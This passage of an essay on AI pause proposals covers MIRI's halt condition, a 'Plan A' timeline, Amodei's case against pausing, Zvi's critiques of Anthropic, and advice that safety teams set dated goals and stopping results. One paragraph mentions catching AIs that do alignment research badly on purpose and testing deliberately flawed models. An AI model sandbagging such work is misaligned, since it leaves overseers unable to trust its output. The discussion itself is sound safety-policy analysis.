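MIRI wants a halt to last until humanity's understanding has "drastically changed", but sets no date for this. It admits that regulators may struggle to tell when that point has come. Soares prefers enhancing human intelligence partly because it would be much clearer whether it had worked. Plan A has both a condition and a date. People give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons only once they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, which Plan A speculates could be around 2040. If reaching that certainty takes much longer, the deal may collapse first.

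A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter as Xerxes offered a more usable condition. People can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, and they need the option of slowing down until they can. Researchers could turn this into a definite goal for the extra time, such as predicting from tests alone, with nearly perfect accuracy, which of several deliberately flawed models will misbehave in a much harder setting. Plan A would also need a way to catch AIs that do alignment research badly on purpose. If two years of work produced neither, everyone would know that two years hadn't been enough.

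Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first and partly because of what AI could do for medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Each year of delay would mean more deaths like his, so delay is justified only if it reduces risk enough to outweigh them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks Amodei hasn't justified his own confidence that companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic comes to believe otherwise, but Zvi sees no explanation of how it would find out. He also says that evaluators haven't received all the access Anthropic promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic asks for a slower pace while signing deals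 for $500 billion of computing power and spending heavily on automating its own research. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying the release of its Mythos model. The complaint and the reply can both be accurate, because a company that expects to race unless everyone stops will prepare to do either. This makes its requests for delay hard to interpret.

### What to write down before starting

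Researchers can avoid many of these arguments if, before they begin, they choose a date and a specific result to reach by then, estimate the probability of reaching it, and name another result that would end the project.

Regular reviews also help. Byrnes published his latest yearly review, *My AGI safety research*, on December 4, 2026, and readers can compare it with his plans for previous years. He notes that the main danger he works on has been the same since 2019. Such consistency can mean that a researcher was right all along or that nothing could have changed their mind. Readers can tell which more easily if the researcher said in the previous year's review what evidence would change their mind.

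Suppose a team starts work in January 2027 on a method for supervising AI researchers. It might write down the following:

- *The goal.* By December 31, 2028, outsiders will hide 50 serious errors in AI-written papers, and reviewers who use the method will find at least 40.
- *The probability.* The team gives itself a 50% chance if the approach is workable and 5% if it is nearly hopeless, assuming it gets ten staff and a stated amount of computing power.
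- *The result that would end the project.* In two tests in a row, reviewers who use the method find no more errors than reviewers who don't.

The stopping result can be much more informative than a missed deadline. If the team finds only 30 errors, it has missed its goal, and the probability that the approach is workable falls from 50% to 34%. Some teams would reasonably carry on. But suppose the stopping result has a 60% chance of occurring if the approach is nearly hopeless, and only a 5% chance if it is workable. If it occurs, the probability that the approach is workable falls from 50% to 8%.

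The team should also name an outsider to judge the tests, and agree to reconsider the date whenever the forecast behind it moves by more than a year. If the computing power doesn't arrive, the 50% figure no longer applies, and the team should publish a new one as soon as it knows, without waiting for the date to pass.
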